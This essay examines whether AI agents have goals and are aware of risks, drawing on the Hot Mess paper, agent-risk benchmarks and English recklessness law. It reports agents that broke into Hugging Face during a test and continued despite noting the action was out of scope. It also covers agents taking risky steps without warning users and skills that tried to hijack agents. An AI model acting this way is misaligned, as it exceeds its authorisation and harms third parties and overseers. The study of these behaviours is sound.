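Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail instead of what they prefer. If capable systems become steady pursuers of the wrong goals, their errors should be consistent. If they become a "hot mess", their errors should vary from one attempt to the next. To measure this, they split errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

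*Bias* is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For example, suppose the right answer is 10 and we measure error by squared distance. A model that always outputs 14 has a bias of 4, no variance and an error of 16, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average. Its error is also 16, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.

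Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on scientific and general-knowledge questions, real software repairs, and questions about AI risk, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. These models all date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Errors became more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning and on repairs that took more steps. The post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this main experiment, which groups questions by how long the models reasoned about them, is also compatible with conclusions other than the paper's.

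Hägele and colleagues accept that harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, though about as accurate. Differences between questions therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison still does not show that long reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may also reason for longer when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

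As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more coherent, while on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Larger models still made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3. Error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.75, although the larger model's answers are less scattered and its total error is a fifth as large. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, complains that the paper slides between this technical sense of "incoherent" and the ordinary one. The distinction matters because a model can become more "incoherent" in the technical sense while behaving more consistently, as in this example.

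An experiment by Hägele and colleagues bears more directly on goals. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, and their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (random error). The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it steadily over many steps.

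### Whether the two studies conflict

Mazeika and colleagues say that larger models have more coherent values, and Hägele and colleagues say that larger models are often more incoherent, but they measure different things. The first study tests whether a model's choices between outcomes fit a single ranking, and the second measures what share of a model's errors on a task is random. The same model could be coherent by the first measure and incoherent by the second if it always ranked curing a disease above saving a painting but failed in a different way each time it tried to design a cure.

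Neither bias nor variance is enough to tell whether a system has a goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a physics question every time has high bias, but it probably has a false belief rather than a wrong goal. An agent that does have a goal, such as hiding its mistakes, might delete a log in one run and rewrite a test in another, so an evaluator who recorded only which tests its code passed could see high variance in the results.

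The disagreement is about future systems. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail mostly in ways that serve no stable goal. They argue that it is very hard to make a complicated system behave as if it were optimising for one fixed objective, and that random errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Soares could accept that errors build up and use this in his own argument, since a system that succeeds at long tasks must be correcting them. A commenter on RobertM's post likewise finds it odd to expect growing incoherence when companies are competing to build agents that stay coherent for longer.

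Both sides may be right about different cases. Failures on the hardest tasks can be mostly random while success on slightly easier ones depends on steady pursuit of a target. Consistent with this, Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers train a system towards a badly chosen objective, greater capability could remove most of the random error and leave the system consistently pursuing the wrong thing.

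### Borrowed goals

A different objection is that even a persistent and coherent AI agent has only the goals people give it. A September 2026 article in Social Europe defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals". The article's test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. By this standard, AI agents are sophisticated instruments, however much they can do.

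The article applies this to the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 while working on a cybersecurity test. Soares's criterion would suggest that they wanted something very much, since they got round one obstacle after another. The article treats the same persistence as evidence against this, because many of their tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, and it argues that a real agent would have questioned them, probably refused, and used its escape to become free.

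This last step assumes that any real agent would want freedom. An agent whose own goal was to score well would have had no reason to leave the test. People also pursue absurd tasks with devotion. The article responds that what matters is whether they *can* refuse. Someone who follows a bad order has to overcome their own judgement or discomfort, whereas these systems have nothing to overcome.

That claim can be tested, and some evidence goes against it. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, models did worse work for harmful causes and sometimes refused outright, so something in them was working against the task. Developers probably trained them to avoid such causes, but that isn't enough to make the reluctance borrowed, because parents and teachers also train children's consciences. If a refusal counted only when nobody had instilled the value behind it, people's refusals wouldn't count either.

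A few of the agents in the July incident declined to take part, for reasons they described as ethical. The article dismisses this as statistical variation, because the same models joined in on other runs. But a choice can be partly random and still depend on a value. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests and 40% of otherwise similar requests that would hurt someone. The harm clearly affects its choices, even though its answer on a given occasion can't be predicted. If it refuses 2% of both, the article's explanation is the better one. An evaluator could run this comparison without first deciding whether the model is a "real" agent.

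### Does it matter where a goal came from?

On most of the theories in the second section, where a goal came from doesn't affect whether a system has it. A surgeon whose hospital assigns her a patient has the goal of saving that patient. Theories of function are the exception because they require a certain history, but training by developers can supply it. The Social Europe article describes the agents as wholly focused on the goals people had given them, so it accepts that they had goals but denies that they had a certain kind of independence.

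The division into borrowed and self-made goals also leaves out goals that training produces by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agent got its unintended target this way, not from an instruction or by reflecting on its values. Soares expects the same to happen with more capable systems. An evaluator who assumed that every goal came from somebody's instructions would not look for these.

Knowing where a goal came from helps predict what a system will do when its instructions change. If an agent tidies a database only because someone asked it to, it should stop when that person withdraws the request, but if training has given it a tendency to tidy whatever it finds, it may carry on, or start again during an unrelated job. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by changing or removing the instruction and watching what the agent does. This works better than asking who first suggested the goal,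 because a system might adopt a goal from an instruction and keep it after the instruction is gone.

The origin of a system's goals matters most for responsibility. The article argues that those who set the goals and conditions of an AI system must answer for what it does, and warns that talk of real agency could give them an excuse. The first point is sound whether or not the system has goals. A dog that bites a visitor may have wanted to bite, but its owner is still responsible for letting it loose. The risk of excuses is a reason to use the word "agent" carefully, but it isn't evidence about what any system is trying to do.

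## What shows that a system is aware of a risk?

A system can have a goal without being aware that pursuing it is dangerous. Awareness of risk, as defined in the first section, involves several abilities, and a system may have only some of them.

Suppose someone whose disk is nearly full asks an AI agent to free some space. The agent may have the general *knowledge* that deleting unchecked files can destroy something important. *Recognition* is noticing that the folder it is about to delete holds the only copy of a thesis. If noticing this has an *influence* on its choice, the agent will stop, ask, or make a copy first. A *report* is a statement of the danger, such as a warning to the user.

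These abilities have different requirements. General knowledge requires little more than remembering what people have written about dangers. Recognition requires picking out the important detail in a particular case, and often looking for it, so it depends more on skill in that kind of work. Recognition influences the choice only if whatever selects the agent's actions responds to the danger and the agent has a safer option it can carry out. Reporting requires a means of communication. A dog that backs away from a cliff edge seems to recognise a danger and act on it, but it can't explain why. The weak chess program also can't explain why it avoids a move that would lose its queen.

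### Avoiding harm without noticing it

Good results don't establish any of these abilities. A lift that won't move while its doors are open protects its passengers without representing them. Developers might train a model to refuse every request that mentions a certain poison. It would refuse both a poisoner and a parent whose child has just swallowed some. Even if the model represented the harm in each case, its refusals would not depend on that representation.

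An evaluator can test whether a model is reacting to a poison's name or to the harm by varying the two independently. One request could mention the poison innocently, and another could describe a poisoning without naming the substance. If the model refuses only the first kind of request, it has a habit of reacting to the name, but if it refuses only the second, a representation of harm is probably guiding it.

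A system can also avoid harm through incompetence. An agent that can't get the delete command to work won't delete the thesis, and an evaluator who counted only lost files would rate it perfectly safe.

### Knowing, recognising and acting

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge, recognition and action on the same cases. They first had several agents carry out tasks in ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate email programs, trading accounts, traffic lights and other tools. From 934 runs, they selected 328 distinct ones in which an agent had done something risky.

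In the knowledge test, the researchers described each case in general terms, such as an agent deleting files without checking whether they mattered, and asked the model whether this was risky. In the identification test, they showed the model the full record of the run and asked the same question. In the execution test, they put the model in the agent's place just before the risky action and let it continue. Another language model then scored the safety of its actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

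| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% | – |
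| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% | – |

The models recognized nearly all the dangers in general terms. They identified 78.2% of these dangers in the records on average, but passed only 13.3% of the execution tests. In one record, an agent had switched a pedestrian crossing to "walk" although it had just read that the crossing traffic had a green light. GPT-4o mini read the whole record and judged it not risky.

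The identification scores are hard to interpret because every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The small Llama-3.1-8B may have identified more dangers than GPT-4 because it was better at recognizing danger, or only because it was more likely to answer "yes" to anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model answers "yes" to 85% of dangerous cases and 80% of harmless ones, while another does so for 60% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones. The first would score higher on this test, but a "yes" from it would multiply the odds of real danger by only about 1.06, compared with 12 for the second.

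The execution scores make the agents look worse than they would in ordinary use. An automatic evaluator had found risky actions in 524 of the original 934 runs, and Tang and colleagues built the test only from runs with risky actions. The pass mark was also strict. In one failed case, a user asked the agent to delete every task with "Test" in its title, and the agent carelessly deleted two unfinished ones without checking first, though the request covered them.

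The models may often have gone ahead without noticing the danger, because the identification test asked them about risk and the execution test did not. When the researchers added safety guidelines to the agents' instructions, DeepSeek-R1's pass rate rose from 15.6% to 69.2%. The agents' helpfulness scores also rose, so they weren't simply refusing to work. The guidelines did not make the models more capable, so much of the original shortfall came from failing to use abilities they already had.

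Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation between models' general capability and the gap between their identification and execution scores (the rank correlation was −0.06). They measured capability by scores on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences. They conclude that more capable models may not close the gap. But a gap can be small because a model identifies few dangers. GPT-4 had the smallest gap because it identified the fewest, although two other models acted about as safely or more so. The result therefore doesn't show that recognition, or safe action, is unrelated to capability. Capability did seem to matter once the agents had guidelines, which helped DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet far more than GPT-4o mini or Llama-3.1-70B.

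### Agents that notice and go on

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen newer models and recorded both what each agent did and whether it warned the user. *Skills* are packages of instructions and code that people download so that an agent can do a particular job. The researchers collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and paired each with a harmless request in an isolated test environment. The models worked through three *harnesses*, programs that let a model read files and run commands. The researchers instructed every agent to put the user's aims before the skill's and to allow for dangers the user might not know about.

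The table gives the share of runs that ended in each way. The remaining runs failed for technical reasons.

| Harness | Model | Risky step, no warning | Risky step and a warning | Avoided it and warned | Avoided it silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 36.5% | 2.7% | 32.3% | 27.0% |
| Codex | GPT-5.3 Codex | 21.3% | 2.3% | 68.4% | 7.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 16.7% | 2.7% | 73.8% | 6.8% |
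| Codex | DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.2% | 2.3% | 39.9% | 19.8% |
| Codex | GLM 5.1 | 15.2% | 3.4% | 64.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 4.2% | 15.6% | 26.2% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.6% | 6.1% | 38.0% | 11.8% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.6% | 8.0% | 64.6% | 6.8% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 2.7% | 45.2% | 28.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5% | 5.3% | 74.5% | 4.9% |
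| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1% | 3.0% | 75.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.0% | 3.0% | 40.3% | 25.9% |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.1% | 7.2% | 44.5% | 20.9% |
| Claude Code | Kimi K2.6 | 24.0% | 6.5% | 50.6% | 15.6% |
| Claude Code | GLM 5.1 | 14.8% | 6.1% | 68.8% | 9.1% |

In every row, most of the agents that took the risky step gave no warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned users in 72.6% of runs and took the risky step in 26.6%. Liu and colleagues therefore present it as an agent that recognises risks but proceeds, yet in about 70% of those risky runs it gave no sign of having noticed anything. When it did warn users, it took the risky step only 11% of the time, compared with 3.5% for GPT-5.4 and 21% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. So agents that noticed a danger usually avoided it.

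A run with both a risky step and a warning doesn't always show that the agent knowingly went ahead. Liu and colleagues include warnings that came after the damage, when the agent may have realised the risk too late. Evaluators should record whether the warning came before or after the risky step. The order also matters for blame, because the law distinguishes recklessness from failing to see a danger.

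An agent may notice a danger without warning about it. Claude Haiku 4.5 silently avoided the risky step in 28.1% of runs, and Liu and colleagues suggest that its safety was partly "incidental". It may have seen the danger, or it may have chosen a harmless route by luck. One could test this by removing the danger from the skill and running the task again. If the agent now follows the instructions it had avoided, it was responding to the danger, but if it takes the same route both times, it probably wasn't.

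Stronger models from the same developer generally gave more warnings. The share of runs with a warning rose from 35.0% for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini to 76.4% for GPT-5.4, and from 19.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek is a partial exception because, in Claude Code, V4 Pro warned users more often than V3.2 but also took the risky step slightly more often (32.3% of runs against 30.0%). These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because developers also change their safety training between models.

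Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much a single model's awareness can change. When they loaded a set of safety instructions before the task, Claude Haiku 4.5 warned users in 89.0% of runs, up from 47.9%, and took the risky step in 7.2%, down from 20.5%. But the four models in this experiment also raised more false alarms, wrongly obstructing an average of 22.5% of uses of harmless skills, so some of the improvement came from a greater readiness to see danger anywhere. When the agents could choose whether to read the instructions, false alarms fell to 1.9%, but the instructions helped much less, because an agent has to suspect a danger before it will look up how to handle one.

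The two studies measure awareness differently, so they seem to disagree about whether it rises with capability. Almost any language model will call a risky act risky when asked. Capability makes more difference when an agent has to notice the danger by itself among ordinary instructions. Understanding what the user wants also helps, because some dangers depend on what the user has authorised, and an agent can't recognise them by looking for suspicious code. On average, Liu and colleagues' agents took the risky step in 35.6% of runs with this kind of danger, compared with 22.0% of runs with plainly malicious skills.

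### Knowing the rule or seeing the harm

An agent's written reasoning may show that it noticed something even when it didn't warn anyone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the reasoning that OpenAI agents wrote while attacking Hugging Face in July 2026 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that agents often acknowledged that their own or other agents' actions were unintended. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", added that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same, and concluded, "We should continue."

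Taken alone, this sentence is better evidence that the agent knew a rule than that it was aware of harm, because it concerns what the task allowed. A student who takes a forbidden calculator into an exam could write much the same without thinking anyone would get hurt. An agent could also foresee harm from an act that no rule forbids.

Other agents mentioned consequences. One decided not to interfere with some of Hugging Face's running machines because of the "huge ethical risks", although it continued with other parts of the attack. This is stronger evidence of awareness of harm, because the agent identified possible harm to others in its reasoning and then decided against the act.

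The two sentences may not show any awareness. Language models have read many discussions of security tests that use the phrase "out of scope", and a model's written reasoning may not determine its actions. But the phrase fit the agent's instructions, which is some evidence that the agent was not just repeating it. An evaluator could test this further by rewriting the instructions to put outside systems in scope. An agent that knows the rule should then stop objecting. To test for awareness of harm, the evaluator could keep the rule but tell the agent that the outside system is an unused copy. If the agent hesitates just as often as before, it was probably hesitating because of the rule.

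An agent that goes ahead with a harmful action may still be aware of the harm, because awareness requires only that its representation of the harm *can* affect its choice, and other considerations may outweigh it. An opinion article in Mint attributes the agents' persistence to a system that rewards success more clearly than stopping. Such training could leave an agent still able to recognise harm but less influenced by it. Wijk and colleagues report that ethical doubts very rarely limited the agents' behaviour. However, they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for whether agents understood that their actions were unintended, and relied heavily on AI agents that made mistakes in the analysis, so their report doesn't establish how common such doubts were.

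### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

A system can also report a general tendency to take risks. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained language models to make risky choices, without training them to describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they chose between lotteries.

This takes surprisingly little capability. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, got the same result with Gemma-2-9B, a small model, by training only a tiny addition to one of its layers. If *W* stands for the layer's original weights and *x* for its input, the new output is

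h = Wx + α b (a · x)

where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers learned in training, and α is a fixed scale. Whatever the input, the addition pushes the model's internal state along the single direction *b*, and *a · x* sets only how far, and which way along it. With this change, all the model's answers to the test questions described it as risk-seeking. Adding one fixed direction, by the same amount every time, worked equally well.

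Researchers disagree about what this means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the result as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal states. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that a model may only be adopting a "self-aware persona" for one subject. In one model, the direction for risky choices had almost nothing in common with the direction for writing insecure code, and neither made the model describe itself much in the other's domain. A simpler explanation is that the push makes risk more prominent in everything the model does, so it picks gambles and also uses the word "risk" about itself. One check would be to have the model describe a cautious stranger. If it calls the stranger risk-seeking too, it has not learned anything specific to itself.

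Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made a similar comparison in *Strangers to Themselves* for more ordinary behaviour, such as giving in to pressure or misusing a tool. They measured how often models did such things under various conditions and asked the models to predict the rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but was higher still, at 0.28, when they saw the items and predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" rather than their own. The most advanced models showed no detectable advantage in predicting themselves.

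Self-reports may still reveal a large change made by training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) gave GPT-4.1 models training that made them broadly harmful, then reversed the change with further training. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first round of training than they did before it or after the reversal. An evaluator could treat a shift like this as a warning sign, but should not rely on a model's account of what it would do in a particular situation.

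A system can also describe itself accurately without being aware of a risk, just as a driver can truthfully call himself reckless and still not see the cyclist in front of him. In the lottery experiments, a risky choice was one such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain reward. Such a choice need not harm anybody.

### Threats to the system itself

To be aware of a threat to itself, a system has to know that the threat concerns it. *Taken out of context* (2023) calls this *self-locating knowledge* and illustrates it with a man who knows facts about the actor Brad Pitt but doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. If he reads that Brad Pitt needs daily medicine for a serious illness, he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a system could read and understand that a certain model will be switched off at noon without knowing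 that it is that model.

Self-protection doesn't always involve such knowledge. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when a sensor registers a low battery, and it needs no idea of itself for that. *MISR* (2024) describes a more demanding ability, *self-reasoning*, in which an agent works out information about itself and uses it to serve an objective. The robot would show something like this if it also responded to a written note saying that someone was about to remove its battery.

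An evaluator could test a language model agent with three versions of the same notice. The first announces the shutdown of the agent's own model, the second the shutdown of an unrelated model, and the third the shutdown of a different model that the agent needs for its task. An agent that reacts equally to all three is responding to the subject of shutdown. If it reacts to every notice except the one about the unrelated model, it may be protecting its task rather than itself. The evaluator should also run the test with and without telling the agent which model it is, because an agent that doesn't react may not know that the notice is about its own model.

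How much capability this takes depends on what the agent has been told. An agent whose instructions name the model needs only one simple inference to see that the notice applies to it, but an agent that has to work out its identity from scattered clues needs much better reasoning. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that improvements in logical reasoning lead towards *situational awareness*, in which a system understands that it is an AI and can reason about its own circumstances. That is plausible for inferences from clues, but the argument is theoretical, and a good reasoner still needs some information about itself to reason from. Blandfort and Pawar's results don't refute the argument, because a model could know which model it is and still be poor at predicting its own behaviour.

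Current agents seem to notice some attempts to take control of them much less often than threats to users' data. In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents warned the user in 70% of runs where a skill tried to send data to outsiders, but in only 19% where it tried to take over what directs the agent's behaviour. The takeover attempts may be harder to tell from ordinary settings, so the difference doesn't prove that agents lack a concept of themselves.

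In the Hugging Face incident, one agent weighed a threat to itself. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts at the test to get information for others. One agreed, then tried to put it off, writing that the step was irreversible and that it was reluctant to throw away what remained of its budget for the task. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it apparently went ahead because the result would help many others. The agent identified a loss to itself in its reasoning, and the delay suggests that this affected what it did. It was reluctant to lose its chance of completing the task, so this is evidence that it was aware of a threat to its goal, but not that it wanted to go on existing for its own sake.

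## How does the law treat those who could not have seen a risk?

Criminal courts often have to decide whether a person who caused harm was aware of the risk. A person is *reckless* if he consciously disregards an unreasonable risk, and *negligent* if he fails to see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. A driver who sees a cyclist and squeezes past anyway is reckless, while one who never looks is negligent. For about twenty years, however, English courts also convicted people as reckless when they had not seen any risk, including children who may have been unable to see one.

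### The hotel and the shed

Before 1981, English courts called a person reckless only if he foresaw the harm and went ahead anyway. That year the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, widened the meaning in *R v Caldwell*, which lawyers usually cite by its 1982 report. Caldwell had set fire to a hotel and claimed he was too drunk to consider that he might be endangering the lives of people inside.

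In *Carry on Caldwell*, Seneviratne sets out the case's two-part test for criminal damage. First, the defendant's act had to create a serious risk of damage that would be obvious to an ordinary, prudent person. Second, the defendant must have either recognised some risk and carried on, or given no thought to whether there was one. Lord Diplock, who formulated the test, did not think a person who didn't bother to consider a risk was any less blameworthy than one who saw it and ignored it.

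That view is reasonable for a defendant who would have seen the risk if he had stopped to think, but the *Caldwell* test also covered defendants who would not have, as *Elliott v C* (1983) showed. A 14-year-old girl of below average intelligence poured white spirit on the floor of a shed and lit it, and the fire destroyed the shed. The lower court read the test as covering only risks that would have been obvious to the defendant herself if she had thought about them. It found that she would not have seen this risk however much she thought, and dismissed the case. The Divisional Court allowed the prosecutor's appeal. The judges were reluctant because they saw no deliberate disregard or mindless indifference in what she had done, but they believed they had to follow *Caldwell*.

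Later courts followed the same rule. In *Regina v Stephen Malcolm R* (1984), the defence asked the court to compare the defendant with a boy of his own age, 15, instead of an adult. The Court of Appeal refused, though it thought the comparison would not have changed the result. In *R v Coles*, about ten years later, a boy of 15 had set fire to a barn where two friends were sleeping. The trial judge would not hear a psychologist's evidence about the boy's capacity to foresee the danger. This was consistent with *Caldwell*, since the boy's capacity was irrelevant if the only question was what an ordinary person would have seen.

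The test also did not clearly cover someone who considered the risk and wrongly concluded that there was none. A careless adult who considered the risk briefly and dismissed it by mistake might therefore have a defence that the girl in the shed did not. Seneviratne notes that the test also did not cover offences of malice against the person, citing the House of Lords' *R v Savage* (1991). Someone who failed to see a danger could therefore be reckless about damaging a shed, but would not be guilty of maliciously wounding a person through the same failure.

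### The boys and the wheelie bin

In *R v G*, two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to some newspapers in the yard behind a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left. The fire spread to the shop and the buildings next to it and caused about £1 million of damage. The boys said they had expected the papers to burn out on the concrete floor, and both sides accepted at trial that neither boy had seen any risk of the fire spreading. The judge nevertheless told the jury to make no allowance for their age. The jury convicted them, and they received a one-year supervision order.

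The Court of Appeal considered itself bound by *Caldwell*. It also rejected an argument that judging children by an adult's understanding denied them a fair trial. It held that the right to a fair trial concerns how a court establishes the elements of an offence, not which elements a state chooses.

The House of Lords overturned the convictions in October 2003. Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, a set of case reports, summarises the reasons. The Lords held that conviction for a serious crime should depend on a culpable state of mind. Knowingly taking an obvious and significant risk of injuring someone is clearly blameworthy, but failing to perceive the risk is not clearly so. Someone who fails to perceive it may be stupid or lack imagination, but the Lords did not think either failing deserved punishment as a serious crime. Under the test they adopted, a person is reckless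 about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances he knows of, to take that risk.

Keating (2007), in *Reckless children*, describes the boys' age as the catalyst for the end of the *Caldwell* test, but the new rule also applies to adults. A clever adult who could easily have seen the danger but didn't is not reckless under it.

### Incapacity and capacity

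The lower court in *Elliott v C* had suggested a rule between *Caldwell* and *R v G*, under which a defendant who gave no thought to a risk would be reckless only if she could have seen it. The table compares how the three rules treat an unreasonable risk that would be obvious to an ordinary person.

| Defendant | *Caldwell* | Lower court in *Elliott v C* | *R v G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the risk and went ahead | Reckless | Reckless | Reckless |
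| Could have seen it but gave it no thought | Reckless | Reckless | Not reckless |
| Could not have seen it, and gave it no thought | Reckless | Not reckless | Not reckless |
| Thought about it and wrongly decided there was no risk | Arguably not reckless | Arguably not reckless | Not reckless |

Only the rule in *R v G* matches the person's actual awareness in every row. The lower court's rule is more lenient towards the girl than *Caldwell*, but it still treats being able to see a risk as the same as seeing it. That may be a defensible way to assign blame, since a person who could have thought about a danger had a fair chance to avoid causing it, but it is a mistaken way to determine what someone was aware of.

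The correct inference runs in one direction only. Nobody can be aware of a risk that he is unable to represent, so incapacity excludes awareness. Capacity does not prove awareness, because people overlook things that they could have noticed. In terms of probability,

P(aware) ≤ P(able to be aware)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI agent could recognise a certain danger. Then the chance that it did recognise the danger can't be higher than 20%. If the evaluator raises the estimate that it could to 95%, the chance that it did could still be anywhere from 0 to 95%, and only other evidence can narrow that range. The experiments in the previous section found a gap between ability and recognition, since models that could identify a danger when asked about it often went ahead when they met it during a task.

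The incapacity also has to concern the particular risk. The finding that the girl could not have seen that this fire would endanger the shed ruled out awareness of that risk. Her below average intelligence was not enough by itself to show that she was unaware, and she may well have known that the flame could burn her hand. Similarly, an AI agent's poor results on mathematics problems don't show that it was unaware that a command would delete a customer's records. An evaluator would have to show that the agent could not work out what the command does or could not tell whose records they were.

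English law makes an exception for people who got drunk by choice. They can't rely on having missed a risk they would have seen when sober, and the Lords kept this exception in *R v G*. The exception holds them responsible for making themselves unaware of the risk, but it does not show that they were aware of it. Similarly, developers who removed an agent's ability to check what it was deleting might well be to blame for the loss, but they would not have made the agent aware of the danger.

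Some lawyers preferred a separate name for unawareness. *The unresolved problem of recklessness* discusses a proposed definition of "heedlessness", which covers someone who gives no thought to a risk that any reasonable person would find obvious. The paper calls this *Caldwell* under another name. A new name would not have made it fairer to convict the girl, but it would have stopped courts from using one word both for people who saw a danger and for people who didn't.

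### Standards that need no finding about the machine

If a crime or a civil wrong requires a certain state of mind, a company might escape liability by having an AI system do what an employee would otherwise do. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to prevent this. They hold that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do, and they propose two established legal methods that don't require finding any.

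One method is to *ascribe* an intention. In some civil cases, a court treats a person who knew a result was substantially certain as if he had wanted it. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other method is an *objective standard*, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actor was thinking. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the AI program had taken reasonable care.

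Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. Under American law, a public figure who sues over a false statement has to show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose a user asks a language model to list someone's crimes, and the model invents several. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the model knew the claims were false or was reckless about it. They compare the model to a defective product rather than a reckless journalist. A court would consider whether its designers chose the training material carefully, tested the model, filtered harmful output and warned users. The ordinary rules would mostly apply to a person who wrote the prompt and published the result, because that person does have intentions. If he designed the prompt to produce defamatory claims about a public figure, whether or not they were true, Ayres and Balkin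 would count that as knowing or reckless falsehood.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal resembles *Caldwell* in judging an actor by what somebody else would have foreseen, but it places the liability on people and companies, who can test a system before they release it. The girl in *Elliott v C* was herself the defendant, and she could not have done better by trying harder. Ayres and Balkin add that the law requires a guilty mind mainly to protect human liberty and to avoid deterring people from harmless or valuable acts. In *Counterman v Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats understood that his words would put others in fear, partly so that speakers would not censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI programs have no such liberty to protect and do not hold back for fear of prosecution.

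Their proposal is stronger than the premise in their title, that AI programs lack intentions. They assert this premise without testing it, and on several of the theories in the second section it is false or at least open. The case for objective standards doesn't need it. Even if an agent foresaw the harm it caused, a court could still judge the company by the care it took, and would avoid a long dispute about the agent's mind. Such a judgment would therefore be no evidence of what the agent foresaw. The presumption that a program intended a result is not evidence about the program either, since the court would presume the same of a program that could not represent the result at all.

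Finding the responsible people may be harder than Ayres and Balkin suggest. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on legal persons that are not human, from corporations to Hindu idols and rivers. She argues that for two thousand years these have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could question, prosecute and replace. AI agents can act without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human behind them. This is a serious problem for enforcement, but finding the agent reckless would not solve it, because there would still be nobody to pay the damages.

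### Attributing intent for a legal purpose

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents kept to goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat such conduct as intentional under a specific legal rule. They apply this approach to recent lawsuits, including claims that a chatbot provider was responsible for a death.

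They separate a system's *status*, meaning whether it has rights and moral standing, from *attribution*, meaning how the law assigns intent and responsibility, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker. They do not propose to make AI systems legal persons. *Governance*, which covers liability rules, regulation and insurance, is a separate matter. Because status and attribution are separate, a court could treat a system's conduct as intentional and assign responsibility for it to the developer, the user or another company involved.

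Unlike a blanket presumption, this approach relies on behavioural factors that could distinguish an agent that pursued a result from one that caused it by accident. But recklessness depends on whether the agent noticed the risks, and its persistence is weak evidence of that.

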